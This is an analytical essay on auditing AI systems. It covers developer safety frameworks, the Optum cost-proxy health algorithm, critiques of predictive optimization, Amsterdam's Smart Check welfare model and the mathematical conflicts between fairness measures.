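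Two hypothetical developers each have a model that gives a novice useful help on 30% of test tasks related to making a biological weapon. The first promised in its framework not to release a model that scores above 10%, and the second set its limit at 50%. If both release their models, the auditor must report a material deviation at the first developer and may find full compliance at the second, although the models are equally dangerous. Vague promises cause a similar problem. If a framework commits a developer only to "consider" delaying a release, an auditor can hardly ever show that the developer broke that commitment.

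A developer thus has a reason to promise less, since each added promise is another it could fail to keep. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this. Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national, international and industry best practices, and anyone can compare companies' thresholds. A researcher, customer or legislator could see that the second developer's limit was five times as high, though the auditor would not have to comment on it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, so holding developers to their promises had broad democratic support, but legislators did not vote on what most of those promises should be.

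Other states have focused on the auditors. According to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), California will create a public registry of AI auditors, bar unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits, and convene groups to develop standards for auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could make audits more competent and consistent, but a licensed auditor in Illinois would still have to work with the framework the developer wrote.

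### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee the results and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

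In principle, this outside assessment goes further than a compliance check. Suppose a developer has installed a filter against questions about chemical weapons, as its framework promised, but users can get around it by rephrasing the question. An auditor checking only for compliance might record that the filter exists, while someone assessing whether it works should find the weakness. But the assessor still starts with the controls the company chose, and may never examine a risk that the company has no control for.

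The accord also leaves the assessment largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. If an assessment's scope is too narrow to cover a serious risk, customers may mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules for assessors, but the gaps are real. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually fill these gaps.

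The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### Where the rules ask about purpose

The EU AI Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment comes closer to the question of purpose. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. This duty is one of the postponed requirements.

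The council buying the housing benefit tool would have to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups the tool is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. The council would also have to explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the council will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It would send the results to a regulator but would not need the regulator's approval. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the EU encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate", so the council might never speak to a claimant.

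The assessment starts from the tool's intended purpose. The Act does not require the council to compare the tool with human caseworkers or to explain why it needs AI. EU data protection law, however, requires an assessment of whether high-risk processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An auditor checking compliance with that law could tell the council that its reasons for the processing were inadequate, for example because a simpler form would do the same job with less personal information.

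In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2023 AI Risk Management Framework addresses the question most directly. It recommends that organisations document a system's purpose and context, consult people outside the team, and then make a "go or no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy it. The council could decide, on the same evidence as in the EU assessment, to keep its caseworkers. But the framework is voluntary, the organisation that wants the system usually makes the decision, and no outside body has to review it.

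Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding such questions to existing assessments as a "power test". The auditor would identify who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation. The auditor would also check whether affected people can challenge a decision and reach a human with the authority to change it. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not make public policy, but they argue that whoever set the system's objective has already made a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. The auditor would report who made that choice and why, and would leave the choice itself to legislators, courts and the people affected.

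## Can an AI system be accurate and still be wrong?

An AI system can predict exactly what its developers asked it to predict and still treat people badly. The developers may have picked the wrong quantity to predict, or an institution may be using predictions to settle a decision that predictions should not settle. An auditor who only measures accuracy will miss both faults. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of three ways a system can fail.

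- A system can predict its target badly. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic put the tool's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021. (AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)
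- A system can predict the wrong target. Some US courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may do this well, but police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who have committed none.
- A system can serve a purpose that nobody should pursue this way. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys relied on how long each patient would live after a transplant. Even a perfect forecast would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed young were more likely to get a transplant. The proposal failed partly for this reason.

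An auditor can check whether a system predicts badly by comparing its predictions with what happened to people like those it will be used on. This comparison cannot reveal that the system has the wrong target, because the recorded outcomes measure that same target. To check the target, the auditor needs separate evidence of the outcome people care about, such as a survey of crime victims to compare with arrest records. Whether the system's purpose is justified depends on what happens when people act on the predictions, what else the institution could do, and how much weight each consequence deserves. An auditor can use data to inform that judgement but cannot settle it with an accuracy figure.

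### The health care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American hospitals. Many of them run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

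The researchers studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

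Hospitals used the score as a measure of medical need, but the software predicted each patient's total medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared the scores with costs and, separately, with health. To measure health, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at test results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that Black patients were in worse health, which matters because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

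Health systems had spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. Because of this gap, a Black patient with five conditions could have the same expected costs, and so the same score, as a White patient with four.

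To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the 46.5% figure comes from swapping patients by hand. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the share of Black patients changed less, but still a lot. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

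| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets as a reasonable guide to who needs help. Choosing illness instead of total cost as the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients.

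### Why an audit of accuracy would have passed it

An auditor who used cost as the baseline would have found the system accurate, with little racial difference in its predictions. Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. In a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, UnitedHealth correctly said the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", but this did not answer the complaint about racial bias.

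A bias audit like New York's would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The impact ratio for White patients would have been about 0.63, and an auditor might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. But Black patients needed more help, averaging 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for White patients, and the software still selected them less often than their health warranted.

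Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the software's inputs, its scores, its objective and medical records showing how ill people were. Outside researchers rarely get access to all of this for a commercial product. Without the medical records, they could have confirmed that the software predicted costs, but not that costs were a poor guide to need.

The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Optum still called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The study's figures weaken this defence, because 19.2%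 of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if it had picked patients at random within each level of risk.

### How to test whether a measure fits the concept

Medical need is a construct, the social science term for a concept that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from algorithms arise when developers treat the measure as if it were the concept. They recommend checking a measure's reliability and construct validity.

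A reliable measure gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the score was unreliable. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. Repeating a test can expose random errors, but weighing yourself again on a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low won't reveal the error.

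Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and apply most of them to the health care algorithm. The table follows their reasoning and, for convergent and hypothesis validity, extends it to the algorithm.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients generally cost more. |
| Content validity | Does the measure capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No. Costs also depend on access to care. |
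| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other well-tested measures of the concept? | Partly. Costs rise with illness, but agreement with another cost-based tool would prove little. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different concept by accident? | Yes. It picks up unequal access to care, which differs by race. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model does not use? | Not equally. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were less healthy. |
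| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Barely. Black patients had 58% more active conditions but an average score only two percentile points higher. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black ones. |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with the accuracy that developers usually report. Developers normally test whether a model predicts its own target for new patients, and this model did. Predictive validity concerns facts outside the model, such as a patient's blood pressure, that should follow from the concept.

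Jacobs and Wallach treat the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%, as a warning sign. That figure alone is weak evidence, because Black patients made up an even smaller share of the sample. The comparison of patients with equal scores is much stronger evidence.

Judging consequential validity involves values as well as data. Jacobs and Wallach say people should ask "What world do we wish to live in?", and they conclude that nobody should use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values worth upholding. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn validity into questions for a team deciding whether to build a system, including whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. But according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity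 has received limited attention in AI evaluation practice.

### The case against deciding people's futures by prediction

Obermeyer and colleagues believe that developers can fix a badly chosen target, and the 84% improvement supports their view. Wang and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental. They criticise "predictive optimization", in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and decides how to treat that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages. They then studied eight with serious consequences, including the health care algorithm, and found seven recurring shortcomings.

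- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her.
- The target may differ from the goal, as cost differed from need.
- The people being scored may differ from those in the training data. Some US courts use a pre-trial tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so they detain too many people.
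- Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137.
- Performance may differ between groups in ways that no change to the algorithm can fully remove.
- People struggle to contest the decisions. Proper explanations and appeals cost money, which eats into the savings that made the system attractive.
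- People adapt to the score. Job applicants, for instance, fill their résumés with keywords from the job description.

Wang and colleagues combine several problems in an invented example. The state of "West Dakota" abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to people who pass a driving test and whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But crashes are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead, and they have no data on drivers under 16. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail cannot appeal effectively because nobody can explain the decision.

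Most people would see this as a bad idea, and Wang and colleagues argue that similar systems in courts and hiring seem more acceptable only because people are used to them. They want developers to have to justify such a system before using it, and they offer 27 questions for that purpose. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the somewhat narrower claim that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

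The evidence gives more reason to be suspicious of high-stakes systems than to condemn them all. Wang and colleagues chose eight important cases rather than a random sample, and they had only partial evidence for many of the 56 combinations of system and shortcoming. They also accept some exceptions. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday does little harm when it is wrong, and even a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest alternatives such as using simple published rules, increasing the supply of the scarce resource, and holding lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

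The health care algorithm shows where the two groups really disagree. Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of cost still assumes that the sickest gain most from the programme. A patient with six well-controlled conditions might gain less from a nurse's visits than someone with two that are out of control. Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that finding who will benefit most is a question about cause and effect that prediction alone does not answer. But the hospital must still allocate a limited number of places. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends treating such a system as a policy change and comparing it with how people would make the decisions otherwise. By that test, the corrected algorithm could be justified despite its flaws if the alternative was for doctors to choose unaided and they left out more of the sickest patients.

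### Asking who chose the target

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a four-question "power test". It begins with how an institution came to choose the target, because so much depends on the target.

- Who defined the problem? The auditor would name each proxy and explain why it represents the underlying social goal.
- Who controls the system? This covers ownership of the data and model, and whether a public body could change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data.
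- Who receives the benefits and bears the errors? A welfare office may save money by leaving claimants to collect documents and file appeals, and the auditor would count that as part of the system's performance.
- Who can contest the decision? People should be able to correct their data, and the communities affected should have a say in the objective before anyone uses the system.

The test would not need a new regulator, and Ragnedda and Ruiu would apply it only to systems that materially affect areas such as work, health, welfare or policing.

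They are probably too optimistic in believing that the first question would have made it impossible to treat the gap between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Optum could have openly named cost as its proxy and reasonably explained that very sick patients are expensive. The auditor would still have needed medical records to discover that the explanation failed for Black patients.

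Ragnedda and Ruiu answer the objection that auditors should not make policy by saying that the auditor would only expose a policy choice that someone has already made. This answer works well for facts such as who signed the contract, but it is harder to apply when an auditor has to say whether a proxy is good enough, because that depends on the goal. A hospital has a reason to predict costs if it mainly wants to cut spending, and a reason not to if it wants to relieve illness. An auditor can point out which goal the software serves without deciding which one the hospital should have.

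### Systems that do not work at all

Focusing on a system's targets and purposes can lead us to assume that it works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI often make this assumption, as its marketers do. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, the researchers studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. In some cases the task was impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. In others the developers had made engineering mistakes, the system had failed in real use, or someone had exaggerated what it could do.

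One of their cases concerns English tests for foreign students in the UK. After journalists uncovered cheating, the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to look for people who had sent someone else to take the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began cancelling the visas of people whose tests were "invalid". About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only some of them by disproving the accusation. Debating whether voice recognition is a proportionate response to cheating would have assumed that the software could identify the cheats, which was in doubt.

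Raji and colleagues see the same assumption in audits of hiring tools. Auditors usually check the four-fifths rule but rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. New York's bias audits have the same gap.

The researchers selected their cases because AI had failed in them, so the cases cannot show how often AI fails. AI models have also become far more capable since 2021, but a more capable model does not help when the necessary data do not exist. No police force has a complete record of when and where crimes happen, because victims do not report every crime and officers find more crime where they patrol more. A more capable model trained on those records would predict the records better, so it might look more accurate while still sending officers back to the streets they already patrol most.

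Raji and colleagues therefore recommend establishing whether a product works before weighing its costs and benefits. This is sensible advice for auditors because performance is often easier to measure than fairness or legitimacy, and a tool that does not work has no benefits to weigh. But critics do not always need to wait for the result. The objections to Clearview AI, for example, did not depend on how well its software matched faces.

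## Can measurement settle whether a system is fair?

Measurement can show whether a system treats two groups equally by a particular definition of fairness, but not which definition to use. A system that treats groups equally by one definition often treats them unequally by another. Amsterdam faced both problems with Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The city chose a definition, tested for bias and corrected what it found, but still abandoned the project after a short trial on real applicants.

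### What Amsterdam built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first check so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

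The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how each piece of information affects the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided features such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision, under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

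The training data had two weaknesses. City employees had labelled which past cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### Four ways to count the same errors

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation through a public records request. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists had to take these totals partly on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results, but they could still compare several definitions of fairness.

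The table gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "clean" application is one that human reviewers did not consider worth investigating.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Of the people it flagged, what share had clean applications? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
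| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share had clean applications but got a flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of the people with clean applications, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A model is fair by one of these measures if the two groups have the same figure. The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An auditor could truthfully report any row, and readers would get very different impressions depending on which one.

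Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials were concerned about the harm of investigating people without cause and wanted each group to bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mainly about the efficiency of the predictions, not their effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a reasonable choice, but it does not protect every individual equally. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. In the data behind the table, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants had clean applications, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants with clean applications would have a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for non-Dutch applicants with clean applications. The city would have met its own standard, but those non-Dutch applicants could still complain of worse treatment.

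### Correcting the bias, and the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

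The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the clean cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, and the gap in the false positive share almost disappeared. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

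The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but the city says it began in April. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no more effective than they were, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

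The unusual mix of cases in the training data may explain the extra flags. Suppose 7% of applicants deserve investigation and the model makes errors at the rates it first showed for Dutch applicants. Out of 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about 31 and wrongly flag about 240, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, although chance may have played a part in such a small pilot.

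The city's account is more favourable. According to a summary of the final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, and this decided the matter. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council backed the decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

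The tests had given Amsterdam good reason to distrust the model, but they had not shown that its caseworkers were fair. The city went back to the caseworkers without correcting the bias it had measured in them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

### Why the measures conflict

A calculation shows why the measures disagree. Suppose a share *p* of *N* people are labelled worth investigating. If the model flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of everyone else, it correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR people and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR.

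The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, so the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones is FDR/(1 − FDR). An FDR of one third, for example, means one wrong flag for every two correct ones. Putting the two expressions together gives:

(1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR) = FDR/(1 − FDR)

Rearranging this gives:

**FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR**

If two groups have the same FDR and the same TPR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model's flags are all correct or all wrong.

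*p* can be calculated for each group from the published figures. The false positive share equals (1 − *p*) × FPR. For Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is therefore 13.70/25.86, or 0.530, so *p* is about 47.0%. The same calculation gives about 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants.

A model could have an FDR of 36% and a TPR of 52% for both groups. Its flags would be equally reliable for both, and it would find the same share of the cases worth investigating in each.

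| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 470 | 597 |
| Correctly flagged (52% of those) | 244 | 310 |
| Wrongly flagged (36% of all flags) | 137 | 175 |
| Clean applications | 530 | 403 |
| False positive rate | 137/530 = 26% | 175/403 = 43% |

The false positive rates are almost as far apart as they were in the city's first model. The difference now comes entirely from *p*.

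But *p* reflects city employees' decisions about each case, which may have been wrong. Suppose the employees had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of the 310 "correct" flags were on people with nothing to investigate. The true FDR for that group would be 225/485, or 46%, instead of 36%. To discover this, an auditor would need someone to review the cases again, ideally without knowing the applicants' nationality.

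### What the impossibility results prove

Researchers studied this conflict closely after a dispute over COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates.

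In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both could be right. She used the equation above, written with the positive predictive value (1 − FDR) and the false negative rate (1 − TPR). If a tool's positive predictive value is the same for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Florida data behind the dispute, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, according to official records.

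A developer can equalise two of the three quantities by letting the third differ. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that equalising the predictive values and false positive rates would mean raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

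- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in both. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges and caseworkers who estimate risk.

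Neither result shows which condition a developer should give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

### Does every correction make something else worse?

Lighthouse Reports compares fairness corrections to whack-a-mole, arguing that when groups have different base rates, reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. This happened when Amsterdam reweighted its data, but the impossibility results do not imply that it must always happen. They prove that the gaps cannot all be zero, which leaves open the possibility of shrinking them all.

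A more accurate model could shrink them all. Suppose that, in both groups, Amsterdam's first model had wrongly flagged half as many people and missed half as many cases worth investigating.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | With half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
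| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make the whack-a-mole claim more exact. They studied risk scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they add up a score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalances between groups, giving more weight to cases where both groups are well represented. They call the total the "unfairness budget", and it always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how differently the outcome is distributed between the groups.

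If a developer changes such a score without changing its accuracy, the total stays the same, so reducing one kind of unfairness increases another. A more accurate score has a smaller total. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness corrections mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another. A small total does not prove that a score is fair, because bias against a group on one measure can cancel out bias in its favour on another in the sum.

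Perfect equality may also be unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of error rates that kept all three within that margin when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

Amsterdam's base rates differed by about 13 points, so it should have been possible there to keep the gaps in true positive, false positive and false discovery rates within five points. For example, a model could have true positive rates of 70% for Dutch applicants and 65% for non-Dutch applicants, and false positive rates of 20% and 25%. Its false discovery rates would then be about 24% and 21%. But such a model would be far more accurate than the one Amsterdam had.

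Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan data, where men and women defaulted at similar rates, they found one at every selection size they tried. In results from a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, they found none. Their program used each person's actual outcome to make the selection, so the results showed that a fair selection existed, not that a developer could find one in advance. A five-point tolerance can also hide a serious difference. False positive rates of 10% and 15% would pass, although people in the second group would be 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

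Adding more measures doesn't remove the need for judgement either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, the system can meet every criterion on the list and still violate another one, even when the base rates are equal. Checking more criteria, if they are well chosen, does reduce the largest difference that could remain. But the theorem sets a very demanding standard, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness, even one that nobody has reason to care about. An auditor still has to decide which differences matter.

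Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, had made a similar point about Smart Check. He wrote to officials that even if reweighting reduced the overall bias against people with a migration background, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. But dividing applicants this finely produces small groups, whose results can be as unstable as some of New York's impact ratios.

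### What welfare recipients objected to

Some of the people Smart Check would assess had opposed it before the pilot. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members, included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the project to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

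The council had three main objections. It thought that treating features such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Better measurement could have helped with the first objection. The city removed age and some other features, and it could have tested for bias against more groups, including parents.

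Measurement could inform the second but not settle it. An auditor could estimate how many people the city would wrongly investigate for each case of fraud it found, and how much money it would recover. If the estimate were ten people, the city would still have to decide whether catching one fraudulent applicant justified investigating ten honest ones.

Measuring error rates could not have resolved the objection about democratic control. The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, years after work had begun, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide. She said that the meaning of bias and the justification for profiling were political or ethical matters, "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

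Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, since a national algorithm had helped the Dutch government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. But Anke van der Vliet, one of the council's longest-serving members, said they had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory.

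Surveys suggest that many benefit recipients would share their distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a study of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by an AI system that wrongly rejected more claims. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to choose the AI, and the others overestimated how much recipients would trust it. Many British participants preferred a human even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, and people's preference for human caseworkers does not make those caseworkers fairer. But the study suggests that a city cannot assume recipients will consent to a system because it performs better, or that other residents can speak for them.

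### Changing what a flag leads to

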